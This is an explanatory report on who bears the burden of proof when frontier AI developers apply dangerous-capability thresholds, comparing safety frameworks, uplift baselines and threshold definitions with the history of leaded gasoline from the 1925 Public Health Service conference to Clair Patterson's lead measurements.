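# Who bears the burden of proof when setting dangerous capability thresholds for AI

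## What is a burden of proof, and what is a dangerous capability threshold?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for abilities that could do severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A dangerous capability threshold describes, in advance, an ability that would require the developer to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. For the threshold to have any effect, somebody has to show that a model has or has not reached it. When tests can't show either, as is often the case, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The party with this burden has to produce the evidence and loses if the evidence falls short.

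### Burden, standard, default and judge

The burden of proof is a concept from law. Black's Law Dictionary, quoted in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, defines it partly as a rule about which litigant loses "when the answer is simply too difficult to find". American courts divide it into a burden of production, which requires a party to offer enough evidence for a jury to rationally find in its favour, and a burden of persuasion, which requires the party to convince the jury. A claimant who produces evidence but does not convince the jury still loses, even if the defendant has proved nothing.

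A trial fixes everything else beforehand. The law sets how convincing the evidence must be, someone with no stake in the case decides, and if the claimant fails, things stay as they were. No such package comes with a new AI model, and people who argue about "the burden of proof" for one are often arguing about different things:

- the burden of proof itself, meaning who must produce the evidence and loses if it falls short;
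- the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before the burden counts as met;
- the default, meaning whether the activity goes ahead or waits while the evidence is inconclusive;
- the judge, meaning whoever decides if the evidence meets the standard.

A developer that must test its model bears the burden of proof only if an inconclusive result prevents release. If the developer can release it anyway, the burden falls on whoever wants the model restricted, even if the developer has run every test anyone has thought of. Those people may never have had access to the model.

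In a hypothetical case, testers want to know whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The model answers written questions about laboratory problems better than most virologists, but when asked to plan the whole process, it leaves out two essential steps. In a trial with a harmless stand-in for the virus, 9 of 20 novices succeed with the model's help, compared with 6 of 20 who have only a search engine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

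With the same test results, the developer can release the model if the rule allows release unless the tests show it can help a novice, but must wait if the rule requires the tests to show that it cannot. If the permissive rule required only "reasonable grounds for suspicion" to block release, the written test alone might be enough to hold the model back. Even under the original standard, the outcome could change if a panel of virologists made the decision instead of the company's managers, since the panel may take a different view of how much the two missing steps matter. The permissive default risks releasing a dangerous model, while the restrictive one risks keeping a harmless and useful model from people it would have helped.

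When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed the stricter set of protections that it calls ASL-3. Anthropic wrote in its report on those protections that it "could not rule out the need" for them and was applying them as a precaution. This was consistent with the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, which let a model keep the lighter safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Doubt therefore counted in favour of restriction. But Anthropic itself judged whether the restriction was needed, and releasing the model with stronger safeguards was much milder than not releasing it.

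### Safety frameworks and the tests behind them

Anthropic's policy is an example of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment. Most also describe how the company will protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the model. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one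 and comply with it. Each developer still defines its own thresholds. Outsiders have so far checked little of how developers follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to scarce public information and the absence of standardised audits.

The evidence that a framework calls for comes mostly from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Some resemble exams and compare the model's answers with experts' answers. Others give the model a practical task, such as a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, because a poor score can mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to draw it out. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations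 had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including prompting the model to reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that there was a low risk it had substantially underestimated its models.

### Compute, capability and risk

Developers and regulators have three main ways of stating a threshold. One is a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training. Anyone with access to the training records can measure it before any testing, but it is crude. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry publication, points out that better algorithms allow smaller models to become dangerous, while many large models have only benign abilities. It recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

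A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries already set such limits. American aviation regulators say that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These figures are based on long experience of how aircraft and reactors fail, and nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics.

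Capability thresholds fall between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. They describe what a model can do. One threshold in OpenAI's framework, for instance, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Developers mostly choose capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's practical argument for them is that a capability is more closely tied to harm than the amount of computation is, and that testers can measure it more easily than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

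Few researchers dispute the convenience, but it has a price. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the circumstances that make it likely, such as who the attackers are. A formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, shows how much drops out. For each route to harm, they compute

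E[H] = N × P × h

where E[H] is the expected harm in a year, N the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. The risk that AI adds is the value of this product with AI minus its value without, summed over all the routes. Take an invented case with 1,000 attempted attacks a year, a 1% success rate and $1 million of damage per success. Expected harm is $10 million. If a model raises the success rate to 2%, it adds another $10 million.

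A capability test mainly helps estimate P. It gives little information about how many people will try, and none about how the developer will release the model. Anterola and colleagues account for release with a multiplier, which is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's servers, less than 1 when only vetted customers have access, and possibly more than 1 when anyone can download the weights and remove the safety measures. The model in the example adds $2 million of expected harm with a multiplier of 0.2, and $30 million with a multiplier of 3. These multipliers are assumptions chosen for illustration, which suggests why developers have not switched to risk thresholds.

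The terminology is not quite settled. Some specialists use "capability threshold" for an ability together with the safeguards that would make it acceptable, and reserve "red line" for an ability that no safeguard would make acceptable. In this report, "capability threshold" means only a described ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

### Compared with what?

Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other tools. The trial with the 40 novices was an attempt to measure it. Since uplift is a comparison, its size depends on which tools the group without the model may use. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI.

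Marginal risk is the risk of harm a model adds to what existing tools or rival models already pose. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider it a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to give good estimates of the total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cautions that the added risk needs to be stated in absolute numbers. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise means many extra deaths from heart attacks but hardly any from sharks.

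The harder problem is choosing the baseline. A developer might compare its new model with the internet of 2021, its own previous model, or a competitor's model released last month. Each later baseline makes the new model look safer. If five successive models each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, each increase looks modest, but the total risk rises by 61%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect and are particularly wary of comparisons with competitors, which at least six companies' frameworks allowed for in October 2025. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' policies, found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. The choice affects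 the burden of proof because anyone who has to show that a model is dangerous has more to prove when the baseline already includes other dangerous models.

### Drawing the line and finding that a model has crossed it

Setting a threshold and judging whether a model has crossed it require different kinds of evidence. To set a threshold, someone has to work out which abilities would lead to severe harm, which takes knowledge of weapons, attackers and defences. Google DeepMind, for example, starts from foreseeable paths to severe harm and works back to the minimal set of abilities a model would need. Someone also has to decide how much harm is tolerable, a value judgement that no experiment can supply. To judge whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, someone has to test that model.

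A threshold's wording largely determines what tests must show. Anterola and colleagues compare two thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's covers a model that gives enough help with attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A convincing demonstration on a test network could establish that a model meets OpenAI's threshold. Google DeepMind's also requires an estimate of how many attacks would follow and how much harm they would cause, so the same model might cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Small ambiguities in wording can also change what must be shown. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and readers noticed that this could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities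 or twice the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities.

Even when a threshold is well defined, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Longer studies have not resolved it, in part because more powerful models are available by the time a laboratory trial finishes. One remedy is to set the threshold at a lower capability level, leaving a safety margin for whatever the tests may have missed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find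 that developers often leave it out.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and they saw conflicts of interest as a problem both in setting thresholds and in applying them. In practice a developer can usually do both, and can revise a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic reached version 3.4 of its policy in July 2026, having revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Revisions may well improve a threshold as knowledge of the threat improves, but they also let a developer change the standard it is judged by, which a litigant cannot do during a trial.

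Leaded gasoline is a useful comparison because, from 1925 onward, its makers faced the same questions about who must prove their case, how strong the proof must be, what happens in the meantime, and who decides. Under the rule that prevailed, known as the Kehoe paradigm, leaded gasoline stayed in use until critics could prove actual harm. Scientists and American courts later undid that rule, so both the rule and its replacement have a history to examine.

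## How did the lead industry come to decide what counted as proof of harm?

In 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead, a poisonous liquid, stops engine knock, the rattle made when fuel burns too violently in the cylinders. They wanted engines with higher compression, which get more work out of each gallon but knock on ordinary fuel. One part of tetraethyl lead in about 1,300 parts of gasoline cured the knock. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive, according to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*. Its largest manufacturer was du Pont, a chemical company that owned a third of General Motors. Leaded gasoline went on sale on 1 February 1923 as "Ethyl", and the label did not mention lead.

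### Early warnings and a halt in sales

In October 1922, before leaded gasoline went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Assistant Surgeon General at the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" from lead dust in busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), the Assistant Surgeon General suggested experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The director advised relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked du Pont's chairman about health effects, Thomas Midgley, who had led the work at General Motors, replied. Midgley admitted that there were no experimental data, but expected the average street to be so free of lead that nobody could detect it.

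General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. The first contract, from September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. Within a year, a new contract required the Bureau to submit papers to Ethyl for "comment, criticism, and approval" before publishing them.

In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died within days, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Newspapers called the additive made there "looney gas". Workers had also died at du Pont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, and at General Motors' in Dayton, Ohio. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, later put the total number of deaths at between 11 and 15. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary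 findings that exonerated the fuel. The findings did little to calm critics, who objected to the study's methods and funding. Ethyl stopped distributing the additive on 5 May 1925, two weeks before a conference that Cumming had called.

### The conference of 20 May 1925

The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), a verbatim transcript, records Cumming opening the conference by saying that no federal law gave the Service jurisdiction over shipments of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. States and cities could restrict it, but the Service could only investigate and advise. Cumming said he had been assured that compulsion would be unnecessary.

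The factory deaths had all come from making or blending the concentrated additive, and most speakers thought ventilation, machinery and medical supervision could control that danger. The main dispute was whether lead from exhaust pipes would slowly poison garage workers and the public. Henderson had warned in a speech that April, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, that poisoning would develop so "insidiously" that leaded fuel would be almost universal before anyone noticed it.

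At the conference, Henderson estimated that exhaust from leaded fuel would carry 1.4 milligrams of lead for every litre of carbon monoxide. He had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets at about 1 part in 10,000, so someone who breathed 4,000 litres of air in ten hours would take in 0.4 litres of carbon monoxide and a little over half a milligram of lead. An authority he cited thought that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning eventually. A worker in a garage, where the air was up to ten times worse, might inhale several times that. But the estimate assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe, and nobody had measured the lead in street air.

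Robert Kehoe answered for the industry, arguing that only proof of harm should stop it from selling the fuel. He was a 31-year-old physician at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired a year earlier to deal with the poisonings at Dayton. He said that if anyone could show "an actual hazard" from handling the fuel or from its exhaust, distribution "will be discontinued from that moment", but that the industry should not throw away such a useful material "on the basis of opinions". Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for Ethyl later in the day, also argued that the companies should need proof before stopping. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon go 50% further, and said the companies could not "quite act on a remote probability".

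Kehoe may well have meant his promise, but it placed the burden of proof on whoever suspected harm, and the fuel would be sold unless they met it. They had to show an "actual" hazard, and Kehoe did not say what evidence would establish one. Howard asked the Surgeon General to weigh the facts, so the companies were not asking to decide alone. But no law required them to keep the promise, so they could still choose whether to do so.

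Several scientists wanted the opposite rule. Joseph Aub of Harvard, who spoke shortly after Kehoe, calculated that putting the additive in all of the country's gasoline would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year, and thought someone must first prove this was not poisonous. M. DeM. Touart, who directed a New York hospital that had treated poisoned workers, replied to the industry's offer that the fuel was under suspicion and should be withheld "until it is conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". Haven Emerson, professor of public health at Columbia, wanted any possibly dangerous new chemical to be proved harmless before it went on retail sale.

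In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) dismisses Touart's argument as weak and ineffectual. The argument did fail, but Touart was not alone in making it. Nriagu also presents Kehoe's promise as a response to Emerson and other critics, but according to the transcript, they spoke after Kehoe made it. They had already heard the industry's terms, and some of them still asked for the reverse.

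Neither side had much evidence. Kehoe compared men who worked around leaded gasoline in Dayton with men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold it. He asked each of the Columbus men about past work with lead. He had results for only ten men in each group. Both groups had lead in their excreta, which he said surprised him. Aub replied that normal people do not excrete lead, and David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, concluded that there had been a technical error and that the results could not stand. Kehoe told the meeting that his data were not "conclusive in any way".

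Health officials from Detroit reported that they had interviewed 170 men who handled the fuel or the additive and found no illness they could attribute to either. Emery Hayhurst reported similar findings from cities in Ohio. Rosner and Markowitz found that Hayhurst, who appeared as an independent expert, was also a consultant to Ethyl. Edsall considered this kind of survey evidence negligible. He said that in every lead trade a few workers show recognisable poisoning, while many more have vague ill health that only careful examination detects. He thought there was clearly a hazard and only its size was unknown.

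The afternoon ended in an argument over whether distribution should stop while the fuel was studied. Emerson and New York State's health commissioner proposed that a committee of experts report by January and that distribution stop until then. An industrial-hygiene official from Pennsylvania moved to strike the suspension, arguing that a committee could not study the fuel's effects if nobody was using it. Howard was inclined to agree that sales should stay suspended, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so. Ethyl's representative E. W. Webb complained that the company was being forced to do what it would do voluntarily. The delegates unanimously adopted a resolution that endorsed as "wise" Ethyl's decision to discontinue sales temporarily. Leaded gasoline stayed off the general market during the inquiry, much as Touart had wanted, but only because Ethyl chose to keep it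 off.

### What the 1926 committee found

The resolution required public funding for the inquiry, which was a real improvement on the Bureau of Mines study. The seven members of the Surgeon General's committee (1926) included Edsall, one of the sharpest critics of the industry's evidence. Public Health Service doctors examined 252 men in south-western Ohio, where some garages still had supplies of the additive. One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number, so that the other examiners did not know who had been exposed. Chemists burned stool samples and measured the lead in the ash as an indication of how much each man had taken in.

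| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.1 mg of lead per gram of ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 | 35% |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 | 34% |
| Garage workers and fuel handlers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | 47% |
| Garage workers and fuel handlers, leaded gasoline | 57 | 71% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 98% |

Leaded fuel made no visible difference to the drivers, but it apparently did to garage workers and fuel handlers, and the difference grew with exposure. Among the more exposed half of these workers, 22% had over 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram, compared with 8% of the less exposed half. Blood tests also suggested an effect. But the doctors found no recognisable lead poisoning in anyone who used or handled the fuel. Their methods could detect it, since they did find it among the factory workers.

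The study also confirmed Kehoe's finding, which the Harvard experts had disputed. Men with no contact with leaded gasoline excreted lead, and so did ten employees of the Service's laboratory in Washington who had no known exposure. The result did not show where the lead came from.

The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. It acknowledged that it had studied few people, all of them adult men, who had typically been exposed for about two years. Even if the fuel had made one garage worker in 50 recognisably ill within that time, a group of 57 would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of containing no case.

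The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), which contains the full study, reports roughly 1 to 2 milligrams of lead per gram in sweepings from the Dayton garage without leaded fuel, and between 3 and 23 in sweepings from the garage with it. The committee did not think it had enough data to say whether exposure to dust was really greater where men used leaded fuel.

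The committee ended its report by warning that widespread use of the fuel might create conditions very different from those in Ohio, and that even slight storage of lead might in time cause recognisable poisoning in susceptible people, or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It therefore wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it. A second conference, attended by some of the fuel's leading critics, adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926.

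Sales resumed that June. The Public Health Service drafted regulations for the states to adopt, and Ethyl voluntarily took up the committee's safety measures for workers. But the Service did not fund the long-term study of the public. According to Nriagu, it instead followed Kehoe's advice that the industry most concerned should pay for further research because there was no evidence of immediate danger.

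### Kehoe's case for a safe level of lead

Most of that research took place at the Kettering Laboratory, which Ethyl, du Pont and others paid for on the University of Cincinnati's medical campus. Kehoe directed it while also serving as Ethyl's medical director. The lead industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of his studies and paid his salary, apart from a dollar a year from the university. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, says that Kehoe held an almost complete monopoly on data about lead. Needleman was a longstanding opponent of the industry, but Kehoe made a similar claim in a letter to the university's president, calling the laboratory "the only source of new information on this subject". Industry funding does not make a measurement wrong, as the 1926 study had shown, but anyone trying to prove harm depended largely on evidence from a laboratory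 that the manufacturers paid for.

Over more than three decades, Kehoe built a scientific argument that leaded gasoline was safe for the public, starting from the claim that lead is a natural part of the human body. Critics suspected that his American control subjects had absorbed lead from industry, so he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and measured lead in the soil, water, food and tableware, and in the villagers' blood, urine and faeces. He found it in the people too, and concluded that a certain amount was normal everywhere, though the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead. If he was right, finding lead in city dwellers' blood was no evidence that gasoline had affected them.

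Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, reminded the 1925 conference that lead is a slow and cumulative poison, which suggested that even a small daily dose would eventually be too much. Kehoe ran balance studies on volunteers, comparing how much lead they took in with how much they excreted. He concluded that, in most cases, excretion rises until it matches intake and the body stops accumulating lead.

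A balance of this kind does not show that the amount stored is harmless. In a hypothetical case where the body loses a thousandth of its stored lead each day, someone who absorbs 0.05 milligrams a day reaches balance at 50 milligrams of stored lead, and someone who absorbs twice as much reaches it at 100.

Kehoe therefore needed a threshold below which lead did no damage. He set it at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) and said doctors had not found poisoning to begin below that level, even in infants and very young children. The claim rested on a strict clinical definition of poisoning. A child who became slower or more irritable, without the recognised symptoms, would not have counted as a case. Edsall had described such vague ill health in 1925, and the 1926 committee had raised the possibility of less obvious disease, so this gap in the definition was not hard to see at the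 time.

Finally, Kehoe turned the argument into a limit for air. He had people breathe lead in a closed chamber and estimated from the results that about 100 micrograms per cubic metre was safe. City air in the 1960s contained about one microgram, which appeared to leave a hundredfold margin. He concluded that the public had no reasonable basis for anxiety, and he was still defending that view before a Senate subcommittee in 1966. But his limit came from methods for managing risk in factories, where working adults were exposed only during their shifts, while infants and pregnant women breathed city air day and night.

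Each part of this argument supported the others. The body's ability to reach a balance was reassuring only if lead settled at a harmless level, and the claimed threshold implied that it did. The claim that lead was natural made levels below the threshold seem normal for humans. To refute the argument, a critic needed measurements from outside Kehoe's laboratory and a way to detect harm that ordinary clinical examination missed.

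### Why the rule suited the company

The historian Alan Loeb, whose analysis Nriagu draws on, pointed out that under the Kehoe paradigm, which Loeb calls the Kehoe rule, "both possible outcomes accommodated Ethyl". If leaded gasoline was harmless, the company had been right to sell it. If it was harmful, proof would take many years, during which the company would keep selling it while the public bore the risk.

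Any permissive default has some of this effect, and a restrictive one would have denied drivers more efficient engines for no benefit if the fuel had been harmless. Ethyl still faced some risk under its own rule, because proof of harm threatened its whole business. The arrangement was so lopsided because the company also paid for the research. It could keep selling the additive while the question stayed open, so it had little reason to fund the studies most likely to prove harm. Meanwhile the stakes grew, and by the early 1950s American manufacturers were using over 100,000 tons of lead a year to make the additive, twice the amount that had worried Aub.

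Nriagu adds that people took the absence of proof as proof of safety. The 1926 committee had found only that there were no good grounds for a ban after two years' exposure, but the press widely reported that it had found the fuel safe. Sparks (1926) noticed the same misreading in *Ethyl Gas*, a satirical article in the communist *Daily Worker*, which was hostile to Standard Oil. The article mocked the filling-station signs announcing that Ethyl was back: "They had an investigation and now everything is sitting pretty."

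The rule's defenders had a reasonable case, at least at first. In 1925 its critics had animal experiments, calculations and long experience of lead in other trades, but they could not show that exhaust had poisoned any member of the public. Even Emerson accepted that health officials could not justify acting until laboratory and clinical findings were reasonably conclusive. Edsall thought the only way to find out how serious the hazard was would be to observe large numbers of people living where the fuel was in general use. That would be hard to do if the fuel could not be sold. The benefits also looked large. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes the industry's claim that it had no alternative as false, and Henderson and Hamilton both doubted it at the time, but nobody at the conference produced a substitute ready for sale.

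J. F. Cole, defending leaded gasoline in 1975, also raised a logical objection to the opposite rule, that industry must prove its product safe. He complained that people who wanted this never defined "proof", and that nobody can be absolutely certain that any substance has no ill effects. This is a fair criticism of Touart's "conclusively" and of Emerson, who wanted harmlessness shown "beyond doubt". It has less force against Henderson, who asked for a halt of six or eight months while independent scientists investigated. The 1926 committee did roughly what Henderson wanted, and given its evidence, allowing sales to resume under regulation was defensible.

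The committee had approved the fuel provisionally, and its decision became harder to defend when the follow-up studies did not appear and the fuel's use grew far beyond the conditions the committee had studied. In January 1959 a Public Health Service committee met to consider raising the maximum amount of tetraethyl lead from three to four cubic centimetres per gallon. Its members had reviewed evidence that included the 1925 conference transcript and the study of 252 men in Ohio.

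## How did Clair Patterson show that normal lead levels were contamination?

The Public Health Service approved the increase in 1959 and set no limit on how much of the additive companies could make. Doctors still accepted Kehoe's view that people naturally carry a fair amount of lead. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), overturned that view. He had come across the problem while trying to date the Earth.

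### A rock with a known answer

As a graduate student in Chicago in the late 1940s, Patterson measured lead in zircons, crystals the size of a pinhead. A zircon contains uranium but no lead when it forms. The uranium then decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of the two metals give the crystal's age. Patterson and a fellow student, George Tilton, tried the method on granite whose age geologists already knew from uranium ore that had formed at the same time. From that age and Tilton's uranium measurements, they could calculate how much lead the zircons should contain. In *Clair C. Patterson*, an interview for Caltech's archives, Patterson (1995) recalled that he always found more lead than that.

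The extra lead came from the laboratory. Patterson was measuring millionths of a gram, about a thousandth of what earlier researchers had needed to measure. There was lead in his chemicals, his glassware, the tap water, the paint on the walls and his own hair. Tracing the contamination took years because whatever he used to test a chemical for lead added more lead.

*The Most Important Scientist You've Never Heard Of*, a journalistic account, describes how Patterson kept lead contamination out of his samples. He scoured his glassware, soaked it in hot potassium hydroxide and rinsed it in double-distilled water. He covered the work surfaces with film and wore a mask and gown. At Caltech, which he joined in 1952, he tore out lead pipes, replaced wiring that contained lead solder, pumped in purified air under pressure and set up separate rooms for grinding rock, washing samples and analysing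 them. There he extracted clean lead from a meteorite, and in 1953 he used it to calculate the Earth's age, which he published as 4.55 billion years.

The granite was as important as the cleaning because it gave Patterson a correct value to check his measurements against. Kehoe had no such check, since nobody knew how much lead an uncontaminated human body should contain.

### Why Kehoe's baseline looked natural

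According to Needleman, all of Kehoe's measurements were too high because his laboratory's reagents, instruments and air contained lead. Such contamination makes samples look more alike than they are. If one sample contains 1 unit of lead and another contains 20, and the laboratory adds 20 to each, the readings are 21 and 40, so a twentyfold difference looks less than twofold.

Kehoe's comparison groups were also exposed to lead. The Americans lived in an industrial country, and the Mexican villagers used lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe reported the pottery and argued that old, well-used glaze released little lead, although Needleman writes that he dismissed it offhandedly. Even if Kehoe was right, measuring the villagers could show only how much lead people in one place absorbed in the twentieth century, thousands of years after people began smelting it.

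Better chemistry had helped to establish the mistake. In the 1920s Joseph Aub's methods could detect lead only in badly contaminated people, and he concluded that everyone else had none. Kehoe used more sensitive methods, found lead in everyone and gained a reputation for correcting an expert. In *Lead Pollution*, an essay from about 1969, Patterson argued that Aub's conclusion had been roughly correct. Kehoe's methods could not distinguish natural lead from contamination.

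Patterson also found a circular step in Kehoe's balance studies. Kehoe measured the lead in his volunteers' food and excreta, but not how much their lungs absorbed. In testimony recorded in the Senate Public Works Committee's *Air Pollution Abatement* (1966), he explained that they excreted slightly more lead than they swallowed, and that this indirectly indicated how much they had absorbed from the air. But this method counts only the inhaled lead that is excreted and misses any that stays in the bones, so it could not show that the body had stopped accumulating lead. Kehoe's later experiments, in which people breathed known concentrations of lead, were less open to this objection.

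### From seawater to the human body

Patterson next studied ocean sediments. He and his colleagues estimated that rivers had carried about 11,000 tons of dissolved lead a year into the northern oceans in prehistoric times, while modern measurements suggested about 430,000 tons. The upper layers of the ocean contained about five times as much lead as the older water beneath, and he calculated that leaded gasoline could easily account for the excess.

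Lead isotopes, atoms of lead with different weights, gave stronger evidence of the source because their proportions vary between deposits. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* describes how Patterson collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen in northern California. The lead in the snow matched lead from Los Angeles air and San Diego gasoline, and differed from lead in prehistoric sediments off the coast. The match linked recent fallout to gasoline, but it didn't show how much of the lead in a person came from gasoline.

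To answer Kehoe, Patterson needed to know how much lead a human body would contain without industry. Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of his argument, acknowledged that scientists could then only estimate this from geochemistry. He started with calcium, which the body needs, and barium, a chemically similar metal that is poisonous. At each step of the food chain, animals absorb most of the calcium in their food but little of the barium. Researchers studying fallout from nuclear tests had already measured this effect. The ratio of barium to calcium fell about a hundredfold from rock to human body, while the ratio of lead to calcium hardly fell. If the body should exclude lead about as well as it excludes barium, people had roughly 100 times too much lead.

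Patterson put the natural amount of lead in an older adult at about 2 milligrams, while the average American carried several hundred. He checked the estimate against the amounts in the body of metals close to lead in the periodic table. Both methods assumed that lead behaves like its chemical relatives, which was plausible but unproven. He also estimated how much lead people absorbed each day:

| Source | Natural (micrograms per day) | Typical American (micrograms per day) |
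|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Tobacco (1½ packs a day) | none | 10 |

A non-smoker in a city therefore absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead, a third of it from the air. Nriagu reports that Patterson estimated preindustrial air contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. By his time, city air contained more than 1 microgram, at least 2,000 times as much. His case that gasoline had also contaminated food was weaker. It relied on a calculation that a thousandth of the fallout on farmland would be enough to matter.

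The paper appeared in the *Archives of Environmental Health* in September 1965. It concluded that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

### Ice, fish and ancient remains

Over the following years, Patterson looked for direct evidence of a world without industrial lead. Polar snow never melts, so its layers record what was in the air. In Greenland his team cut two-foot blocks from the walls of deep tunnels with acid-washed saws. The snow contained about a thousandth as much lead as the purified water in most laboratories. Its lead content was already 25 times the natural level at the start of the Industrial Revolution, reached 150 times that level by about 1940, and then tripled in two decades.

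The ice showed that lead in the air had risen greatly. The jump after 1940 fits the growth of driving, but timing alone cannot distinguish lead from gasoline and lead from smelting, and smelters must account for much of the earlier rise. The ice also could not show how much lead had entered people. Patterson recalled that other laboratories could not repeat such measurements until about 1980, so for years the results depended on his laboratory alone.

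Needleman describes two other kinds of sample. Patterson measured lead in tuna from deep in the Pacific, which are large animals that lived far from roads and factories. But fish are an uncertain guide to humans, and industrial lead had reached the oceans too. Mummies from before the Iron Age, buried in sandy soil, were a more direct test of his estimate, although buried remains can exchange metals with the soil. Needleman reports that modern people had 100 times as much lead in their bodies as people did before metal technology. In 1995 Patterson said that accurate measurements, which had taken about 25 years, put the factor at 1,000, so his original estimate had been too low. But old bones could not show whether people with less lead had been healthier.

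### From exposure to harm

Kehoe had called the usual level of lead "normal", which readers easily took to mean natural and therefore harmless. Patterson proposed using "typical" for the level people now have and "natural" for the level they had before human activity contaminated them. In blood, he put the natural level below 1 µg/dL, the typical American level at 25 and classical lead poisoning at 80. Patterson therefore thought that a level Kehoe considered comfortably below the danger line was at least 25 times too high.

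The distinction refuted the argument that common lead levels must be safe, but it did not prove them harmful. To argue that they were harmful, Patterson relied on a general principle of toxicology, which he later put to the Senate: "There is no abrupt change between a response and no response." He said classical poisoning was one extreme of a continuum. Lead was known to interfere with enzymes, so it probably had some effect below 80 µg/dL. But the effect might have been too small to matter at 25 µg/dL, and Patterson had not measured the health of anyone at that level. He inferred harm from strong evidence of exposure, and he wrote in the essay that the average American was affected "probably with adverse effect".

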